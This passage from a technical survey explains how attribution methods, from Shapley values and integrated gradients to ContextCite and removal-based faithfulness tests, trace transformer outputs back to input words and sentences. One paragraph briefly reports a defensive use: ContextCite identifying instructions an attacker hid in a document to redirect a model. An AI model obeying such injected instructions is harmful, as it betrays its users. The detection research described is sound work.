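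Leave-one-out and the gradient also separate them, but their zeros are ambiguous because both words would also score 0 in a classifier that ignores them and labels everything positive. Comparing leave-one-out scores with Shapley values helps resolve the ambiguity. A word with a substantial Shapley value and a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text. A leave-one-out score well above the Shapley value suggests that the word works only in combination with others.

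Real reviews often contain several words of praise, any one of which may be enough for a positive label. The invented classifier from earlier labels a review positive if it contains at least seven words of praise. In a review with ten, each word of praise has a leave-one-out score of 0. Each has a Shapley value of 0.1, because the ten words are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1. The Shapley value would be the same for any threshold from one to ten. Of these three measures, only the size of the smallest deletion that flips the label, four words here, reveals the threshold.

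The usual remedy is to score pairs of words as well as single ones. The basic quantity is how much the effect of two words together exceeds the sum of their separate effects:

$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For OR this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which indicates that the words are redundant, and for AND it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, which indicates that both words are required. The phrase "not bad" would typically have a positive pair score, since each word alone suggests criticism but together they suggest mild praise.

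Sarpong and Commey describe two methods that build on this idea. The Shapley-Taylor index extends Shapley values to groups of words, and Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients to its own scores. The toy classifiers get these results, where the pair column for Integrated Hessians adds the scores for the two orders of the words:

| | "superb" | "moving" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
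| Shapley-Taylor, AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, OR | ¾ | ¾ | −½ |
| Integrated Hessians, AND | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Each row sums to 1, and both methods now distinguish the classifiers, although they assign different amounts to the pair. The explanations are longer and take more computation. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs, and Integrated Hessians needs about $K^2$ gradient computations, while integrated gradients needs $K$. Pairs are also not always enough, because a rule may depend on a larger group, such as seven words together, and the number of possible groups soon becomes unmanageable.

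### Choosing the baseline

The toy calculations assumed a baseline with neither word. If the baseline already contains "superb", the AND classifier outputs 0 for it, and integrated gradients gives the whole difference of 1 to "moving" and nothing to "superb". The OR classifier already outputs 1 for this baseline, so both words get 0. These scores are as correct as the earlier ones, but they describe what "moving" adds to a review that already contains "superb".

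For a text classifier, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a baseline in which every embedding is zero, and advises choosing a baseline for which the output is near zero. If the output is a probability and there are two labels, it can't be near zero for both, because the two probabilities sum to one. The words' scores add up to the difference between the review's probability and the baseline's, so no word is credited with the baseline's probability. Suppose the classifier gives our review a 98% probability of being positive. The scores then add up to 28 percentage points if it gives the baseline 70%, and 88 if it gives the baseline 10%.

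The choice of baseline can change a score's sign. If a word's embedding is the single number 0.3 and the classifier multiplies it by 2, the word scores $2 \times (0.3 - 0) = +0.6$ against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the average embedding, say 0.5, the word scores $2 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues found that scores from a zero baseline and an average baseline can have opposite signs for most inputs.

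A user who doesn't want to depend on one baseline can average the scores over many. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, draws its baselines from the training data, so the scores show how this text differs from typical ones. Averaging multiplies the computation by the number of baselines.

Another possible baseline is a text with the contrast label. If the baseline is "A dull and lifeless film", the words "A", "and" and "film" have the same embeddings at both ends of the path, so integrated gradients gives them scores of exactly zero. It attributes the whole difference in output to the two substituted words. This combines an attribution with a counterfactual edit and makes the comparison explicit. It is simplest when the edit keeps the number of tokens the same.

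Sarpong and Commey object to leaving the baseline unstated or presenting the scores as the only correct ones, but not to the dependence itself. They don't consider disagreement between methods a fault in itself either. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Methods can disagree simply because they measure different things, as when leave-one-out gives 0 and 0 for the OR classifier and Shapley values give ½ and ½. Under their proposed ten-item checklist, anyone who publishes attributions would state, among other things, the output explained, the baseline, what it means for a word to be absent and the number of samples or steps.

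Stating the choices makes a score reproducible, but doesn't ensure that it is relevant to the reader's question. Few readers of a highlighted text will know that a word was treated as "absent" by replacing it with a row of zeros.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The methods so far treat the model as a function from texts to outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through its layers. It starts with the output, calls this number the relevance, and passes it backwards from each layer to the one before until it reaches the words. Where a unit $j$ adds up contributions $x_i w_{ij}$ from the layer below, each contribution gets relevance in proportion to its size:

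$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, and has a relevance of 4, the inputs get 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. Conserving this total is the main principle of LRP. A word's final score is its share of the output under the chosen rules.

LRP began as a method for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads, but did not trace the scores back to the input words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early transformer versions also skipped the small network that follows attention in each layer.

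*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for the whole transformer. Functions that act on one number at a time pass all their relevance to that number, and the step that rescales each vector also passes all its relevance to its input. Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by value vectors. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, as Shapley values with a zero baseline would, which is the same half-and-half split as in the AND classifier.

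The attention weights come from softmax, which needs its own rule. With $x_i$ the inputs to softmax and $s_i$ its outputs,

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

Suppose the softmax inputs are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The first input gets $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$, and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. They count the bias as part of the total, but the words' scores alone may not add up to the output.

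These scores take little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses them as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. The memory-saving form of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length.

### Is relevance propagation any better?

The rules can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. This violates implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023)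 defines as the requirement that scores depend only on the function a model computes, not on how the model computes it. Gradients, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all satisfy this requirement.

In another test, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but performed the operations in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. It is unclear how much this affects a full transformer, because the softmax between the two multiplications prevents the same test.

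The table compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP that holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the value vectors. The first two columns come from Achtibat and colleagues, who gave Llama 2 7B texts and replaced their tokens one after another, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest. A larger gap between the two resulting curves counts as better. The last two columns come from You and colleagues and give each method's average correlation with leave-one-out scores in BERT.

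| | Removal, film reviews | Removal, next word | Leave-one-out, short reviews | Leave-one-out, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Gradient times input, which You and colleagues did not include in their comparison, scored only 0.12 and 0.18 on the removal tests, close to a random ranking. AttnLRP is best in the first two columns but well behind CP-LRP in the third. You and colleagues conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error, because the rule relies on the local slope but removing a word is not a small change.

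That conclusion treats leave-one-out as the correct answer, and the OR classifier shows why this is risky. When two words can replace each other, a method that gives each half the credit will disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. You and colleagues' own removal test also suggests this. On long film reviews, which tend to repeat their verdict, ranking words by leave-one-out produced a gap of 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On short reviews, the three were nearly equal, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79. Removal tests have problems too, since they run the model on damaged text, but a ranking that gives redundant words no credit poorly predicts what happens when many words are removed together.

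## How is text written by a language model traced back to words in its prompt?

A language model predicts each token of its answer in a separate step, so a complete attribution of the answer has far more scores than an attribution of a single label. A 100-token answer to a 500-token prompt has 50,000 scores, one for each pair of prompt token and answer token. Earlier answer tokens also influence later ones, which adds 4,950 pairs within the answer.

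Most methods keep the answer as the model wrote it and measure how its probability changes. For a prompt $x$ and answer tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the log-probability of the answer is a sum:

$$\log p(r \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Running the model once on the prompt followed by the answer gives every term, which is much faster than generating a new answer. Many methods also score whole sentences rather than tokens, so a reader has tens of scores to look at instead of thousands.

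### One word instead of another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When they ask why the model predicted "barking" rather than a specific alternative, the scores point to "dog" if the alternative is "crying" and to "stop" if it is "walking".

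To get these scores, they apply existing attribution methods to the difference between two logits. With leave-one-out, the contrastive score of prompt token $i$ is

$$\big[z_a(x) - z_a(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[z_b(x) - z_b(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

where $a$ is the token the model chose, $b$ is the alternative, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with the embedding of token $i$ set to zero. One of their grammatical examples is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the alternative is "don't". The table uses invented logits for the word after "lights".

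| | Logit of "doesn't" | Logit of "don't" | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 6.0 | 5.0 | | |
| Without "sketch" | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Without "lights" | 5.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The word "lights" raised the model's score for both verbs but raised it more for "don't", so it favored the plural over the singular "doesn't". The ordinary attribution score misleadingly suggests that "lights" helped to produce "doesn't".

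Yin and Neubig tested 12 kinds of grammatical contrast on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. For each sentence, they used a rule to pick out the word that determines the correct form, such as "sketch". Contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow as the word got farther from the predicted word. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. But the test assumes that the model relies on the word the rule picks. The "A" at the start of the "sketch" sentence also signals a singular subject, and if GPT-2 relied on that, a faithful explanation would score lower for showing it.

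They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Ordinary gradient-times-input scores raised this to 64.0%, and contrastive ones to 65.6%. Accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary leave-one-out scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The contrastive gains are statistically significant but small.

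Someone still has to choose the alternative from tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive scores against 10,000 common words and grouped the alternatives that needed similar evidence. For the target "he", the words "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group, and the model often used names such as "Veronica" to choose the gender. This grouping leaves fewer alternatives to consider, but it describes the model's tendencies over many sentences rather than a single choice.

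### Removing sentences from the prompt

People often give a language model several documents and ask a question about them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence in those documents by its effect on the answer, or on any part of the answer that a user selects.

1. It picks a random subset of the sentences, each with a chance of one half, and deletes the rest. It repeats this to get, say, 32 shortened versions.
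2. It runs the model on each version and records the probability $p$ of the original answer.
3. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the results from which sentences were present.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{v} \Big(\log\frac{p_v}{1 - p_v} - b - \sum_j w_j v_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present in version $v$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues transform the probability because it can't leave the range from 0 to 1, while a weighted sum can. For long answers the transformed value is almost the same as the log-probability, since $p$ is tiny. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 90% each has $p \approx 0.00003$.

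The last term pushes most scores to exactly zero, so the method needs fewer versions of the context. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Because 32 results can't generally determine 98 unknown scores, the method works only if few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in news summaries and question answering. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

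Apart from the penalty, this method is LIME with every version weighted equally, so two sentences that state the same fact should share the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Using 32 versions of the prompt, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, similarity of meaning and average attention weights. Attention came close on Llama 3 but did badly on Phi-3 mini. One of their two metrics is the fall in log-probability when the highest-scoring sentences are removed. The other measures how well the summed scores predict the ranking of the probabilities after random sentences are removed. ContextCite's fit is trained on nearly the same task, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't use removals, although its scores are also meant to predict the effect of removals.

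A more independent test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases, for both handwritten and automatically optimised attacks.

Even 32 runs per statement add up over many answers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removal experiments to find which attention heads' weights predict the effect of removing a source. A user can then score sources for new answers from those weights, without further removals.

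### A source that influenced the answer may not support it

Suppose a document says "The museum is closed on Mondays, except in August", and the model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays in August. The sentence influenced the answer, and removing it would probably make the answer much less likely, even though the sentence contradicts the answer. If a document instead says that Paris is the capital of France and the model repeats this, the sentence supports the answer, but removing it may not change the answer because the model learned the fact in training.

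Cohen-Wang and colleagues call sources that cause a statement "contributive" and sources that support or imply it "corroborative". AI assistants' citations are usually meant to be corroborative, and researchers evaluate them that way. Corroborative sources help a reader check whether an answer is true, but a developer who wants to know where a mistake came from needs contributive ones. The museum answer might have no corroborative sources, but a list of its contributive sources would lead the developer to the sentence that the model misread.

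Attribution can also help a model check its own answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two question-answering datasets, the model distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better this way than when it received the whole context.

### Influence that passes through the answer

When ContextCite scores a late sentence of an answer, it leaves the earlier sentences in place, which can hide the prompt's influence. For example, a prompt might contain "A pen costs 2 dollars. Tom buys 6 pens. He pays with a 20-dollar note" and a question about his change. The model writes "The pens cost 12 dollars" and then "He gets 8 dollars back". Deleting the price of a pen from the prompt may hardly lower the probability of the last sentence, because the model can still use the 12 dollars in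 its own answer.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score the influence of every earlier sentence on each new one, including sentences that the model wrote itself. Any attribution method can supply the scores. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to one. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $j$ in sentence $i$, the total influence along all routes is

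$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This resembles attention rollout, with sentences in place of layers. In the example, the last sentence might take 0.6 of its influence from "The pens cost 12 dollars" and 0.4 from the 20-dollar note. If that intermediate sentence depends equally on the price and the number of pens, each gets $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Methods that count only direct influence would give both a score of zero.

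Walker and Ewetz added their graph to five attribution methods and ran them on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one kind of test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores and tracked the probability of the output. Adding the graph improved the result in all 80 comparisons they report for three datasets in the main text, by an average of 16% for maths problems and 11% for the other two.

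Their larger figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from their own metric. They inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and checked whether the scores covered all the original sentences. A sentence counts as covered only if its share is between half and one and a half times an equal share. In the pen example, scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would get the maximum score. A method that gave the 20-dollar note a share of 1 would score zero, because even that sentence would fall outside the range. The metric therefore favours evenly spread scores, and following several routes tends to produce them. It would also penalise a faithful explanation of an answer that depended mostly on one sentence.

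Another problem is that the rescaled scores for a generated sentence always sum to one, so they attribute the whole sentence to the prompt even if the model answered from what it had learned in training. ContextCite can give every prompt sentence a score near zero in that case. Setting negative scores to zero also hides prompt sentences that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse, but they did not compare their method with ContextCite.

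### Adding curvature to the score

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, return to single tokens. They give earlier token $i$ a score for its influence on the next token by combining three quantities:

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i)$$

$M_i$ follows attention from the predicted token back to token $i$, much like rollout, and also accounts for the length of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes (the Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives). $D_i$ measures how much masking token $i$ changes the probabilities for the next token. The experiments set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5.

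The curvature term is meant to help when a token matters but its gradient is close to zero, but its correction can be far too small. For the saturated function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, the gradient at $x = 1$ predicts a fall of 0.034 when the input drops to zero. Adding the curvature term raises this to 0.118, but the true fall is 0.993. The masking term $D_i$ is better suited to such cases because it measures the effect of an actual change. However, multiplying by $M_i$ can still leave a token with a low score if little attention leads to it.

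HETA's reported margins over other methods are very large. On a test of long-distance relations between words, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3, while the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. The metric perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores and measures the change in the model's output probabilities, which is close to what $D_i$ already measures.

A second benchmark joins a story passage to a science passage that answers a question. The metric is the share of attribution on annotated tokens in the science passage minus the share on the story. All shares sum to 1, so the metric can't exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and up to 3.78 for the best competing method. These scores therefore can't be used as evidence. They also describe the tokens as "human-annotated", but GPT-4o and GPT-5 annotated them.

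HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For Llama 3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers.

### Models that return only text

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, not gradients or attention weights. A user can still delete sentences from the prompt and compare the new answers with the original, but this takes many queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate program to predict which sentences are important.

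One method trains two networks. The first learns to tell real pairs of prompts and answers, collected from the target model, from mismatched ones. It gives each pair a number, the energy, which should be low when the prompt and answer belong together. The second network, the interpreter, is then trained to select a few prompt sentences for a given answer sentence. The selected sentences should have low energy with that answer sentence, and the remaining ones high energy.

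Collecting the interpreter's training data took 20,000 queries, but the trained interpreter needs none. The version of LIME it was compared with used 1,000 queries per prompt, so the interpreter uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. If 32 queries per prompt were enough, as in ContextCite, the threshold would be 625 prompts. However, ContextCite requires the probability of a fixed answer, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

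In one test, the target models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues had the model write again from only the selected facts and from only the remaining ones. They measured how well each version preserved the original sentence, then subtracted the score for the remaining facts from the score for the selected facts. The table gives this difference for Llama 3.1 8B under three measures, where higher is better.

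| Method of selection | New text implies the sentence | New text has a similar sentence | Likelihood of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own selection | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues treat the first column as the gold standard, partly because likelihood favours methods that use likelihoods. That objection is fair for some methods, but not for the text-only LIME or word matching, which don't use likelihoods and are still far ahead of the interpreter in the last column. The researchers attribute this lead to overlap in wording. LIME is also slightly ahead in the first column, so the interpreter's main advantage is that it takes less compute.

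The paper describes its method as observational, not causal. The interpreter has access only to the text, and learns which prompt sentences tend to occur with which answers. It would select the same sentences whether the model took its answer from the prompt or gave the same answer from memory. Its selections therefore don't show whether a sentence influenced the answer or only supports it.

### Scoring parts of the model

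Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, score internal components, such as attention heads, instead of words in the prompt. They use pairs of inputs that lead to different next words, for example a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each component $H$, they blend its value in the run on the original input with its value from the altered input. The original value gets the weight

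$$\alpha_H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_H + c_k)}}$$

where $s_H$ is the component's learned score and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the weights of all components sum to $k$. At each training step it picks a random $k$ and adjusts the scores so that the model prefers the original next word as strongly as possible. The same scores have to work for every $k$, so they produce a single ranking in which the best ten components are always among the best hundred. This nesting gives the method its name, after the Russian dolls.

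On a public benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, replaces the others with values from the altered input, and measures the logit difference between the two words as a fraction of the full model's. The method learns to maximise this same fraction. The score would be about 1 if the selected components reproduced the full model's preference however many were kept, so a score of 5.6 means that they produce a preference several times too strong.

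Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has no upper limit. They add a second metric that measures only whether the model still prefers the original word and gives more weight to small sets of components. By that measure, their method is the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

The scores describe a whole dataset, so they can show which heads matter in general for choosing between "doesn't" and "don't". To learn whether "sketch" or "A" was responsible for the choice in one sentence, a user still has to score the words in that sentence.

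## Does deleting or masking words reveal what a transformer relies on?

Several of the comparisons so far ranked attribution methods by removing high-scoring words or sentences and rerunning the model. AttnLRP outperformed integrated gradients on this test, and ContextCite outperformed gradient norms. These rankings are useful only if the change in a model's output when parts of a text are removed shows what the model relied on in the full text.

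### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two formulas that later tests reuse. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for the label it gave text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

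where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the selected words. They also have low sufficiency, because the selected words alone keep the confidence up. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.)

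Suppose a classifier gives "A superb and moving film" a 98% probability of being positive. The scores below for three possible explanations use invented probabilities for the shortened texts.

| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "moving" | 40% | 0.58 | 95% | 0.03 |
| "superb" | 93% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.08 |
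| "film" | 97% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.48 |

Selecting only "superb" gives a good sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score, because "moving" can support the label by itself. Using both measures can distinguish rules that a single set of scores cannot. For example, Shapley values were identical for the toy OR classifier, which needs only one of the two words, and the AND classifier, which needs both. On both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, "superb" scores 0 in the OR classifier and 1 in the AND classifier.

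An attribution ranks words instead of selecting them, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. A deletion curve uses finer steps, plotting the model's output as words are removed, starting with the highest-scoring.

They tested three methods on a classifier that passes BERT's vectors through an LSTM. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for three of the datasets.

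| | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129; 0.097 | 0.037; 0.122 | 0.105; 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142; 0.112 | 0.059; 0.136 | 0.180; 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187; 0.093 | 0.212; 0.014 | 0.437; 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.058; 0.330 | 0.034; 0.122 | 0.081; 0.487 |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. On fact-checking, for example, attention's comprehensiveness is 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. LIME had the best value on both measures in six of the seven datasets. On film reviews, attention matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME did, so the more plausible explanation was less faithful by this test.

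Such tests are useful because they act on the model itself. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks right, and no other explanation method has to serve as the correct answer, as one does in Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients. The measures also take little computation and need only the model's outputs. However, DeYoung and colleagues describe how best to measure faithfulness as an open question, and later work has raised serious objections.

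### Predictions that survive on fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues removed the least important words instead of the most important ones. Their procedure, input reduction, scores every word with gradient times input, deletes the lowest-scoring word and repeats while the prediction stays the same. A beam search over the five least important words finds even shorter texts.

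They applied it to three models that predate BERT. One answered questions about a paragraph, one judged whether a first sentence implies or contradicts a second, and one answered questions about photographs. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact.

In one example, a model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" using a paragraph that says Nikola Tesla funded his Colorado Springs experiments with John Jacob Astor's money. When the question was cut to just "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the shortened inputs kept 2.3 words of a question about a paragraph, 1.5 words of the second sentence in a pair, and 2.3 words of a question about a photograph.

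People could not do the same. With the reduced versions, their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the photographs from 76% to 41%. When choosing between a reduced text and one shortened at random to the same length, they picked each almost equally often.

By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$, which makes it a better explanation than the complete question, which scores 0. Yet hardly anyone would accept that the word "did" explains the model's answer. The paragraph was still in the input, and the model may have picked the phrase in it that most resembled an answer.

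Feng and colleagues blame the models, which are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data because they were never trained to be uncertain there. In another example, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question is where the Broncos practised. The first word deleted was "Broncos". Without it, the question could mean either team, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed. This deletion exposed a real fault, since the model did not need the word that decides the answer. A result from the first deletion seems easier to trust than one from the last, because the text is still close to a normal question.

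The scores also changed as the text shrank. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next. A ranking computed only on the full text can therefore be out of date after a single step of a deletion curve.

To remedy this, they trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on reduced texts. The paragraph questions could then be reduced only to 5.0 words, up from 2.3, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed little, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Models with similar accuracy on normal text can therefore react quite differently to fragments, which is a problem for any test that relies on them.

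### Lost evidence or an odd text?

A classifier's training data rarely includes texts with missing words, so a text with words deleted or masked is usually an out-of-distribution input. If deleting words from a review leaves "A and film" and the probability of "positive" falls from 98% to 40%, the drop may come from the lost evidence or from the oddness of the remaining text. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019.

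Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version of the objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what changed the prediction. A model that had been trained on such fragments might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

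Their own objection is that readers expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on things such as the random starting values of training. They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that labels the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose one training run gives the lone mask a 30% probability of being positive and another gives it 80%. If both classifiers give "superb" 98%, its score, the drop in probability when it is masked, is 0.68 in one and 0.18 in the other, even if they agree on every word in the dictionary.

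This seems the stronger argument, because the objection is only to how readers interpret the measurement, not to the claim that deletion measures something real about the model.

How a word is removed matters too. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on sentence pairs, and ten of each on film reviews. They removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked all attention to them. Setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. Deleting the tokens and closing the gaps lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention.

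The method that produces the most natural text has a language model fill the gaps in many ways and averages the classifier's outputs. Surprisingly, it was among the worst, often more than ten points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but that inference is doubtful here because the language model may change the meaning of the text. If it fills a gap with "dull" where the review had "superb", a classifier that then outputs "negative" has correctly classified an ordinary sentence.

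### Retraining after the words are gone

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to make the gaps familiar by training again. The procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and it works on a whole dataset:

1. Score the words of every text with the attribution method under test.
2. Mask the top 10%, say, in all the texts, and train a new classifier on the result.
3. Measure the new classifier's accuracy, then repeat with larger shares.
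4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after masking random words.

If accuracy falls faster than it does with random masking, the method has found words that carry information about the label. The oddness of masked text is a much less likely explanation for the drop, because the new classifier has trained on texts with gaps.

Redundant words can make a faithful attribution fail a test that masks the top-scoring words and retrains the classifier. Suppose each review repeats its verdict ten times and the classifier uses only one of the repetitions. A faithful attribution marks that one, but the retrained classifier learns from the other nine and stays accurate, so the attribution looks worthless. In 2022 Madsen and others proposed a recursive version of the test, which computes new scores with the retrained classifier after each round and uses them to choose the next words to mask,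 so that later rounds mask the other repetitions too.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) list three problems that recursion leaves unsolved. Every step requires another training run. The positions of the masks may reveal the correct label to the new classifier. The most serious problem is that the accuracy is measured on this new classifier rather than the one being explained.

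The classifier that MiCE explained, for example, relied heavily on ratings such as "7/10". If a researcher masked every rating and trained a new classifier, it could learn to use the praise and complaints instead, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that ratings hardly matter, which would be false for the original classifier, though fair for the dataset. Hase and colleagues also note that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it can't be used to check the explanation of a single review.

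### Models that learn to read texts with gaps

The alternative is to train the classifier that people will use on texts with missing words as well as full texts. Hase and colleagues gave their classifiers a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Average accuracy over six datasets fell by 0.7 points. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing a word almost disappeared.

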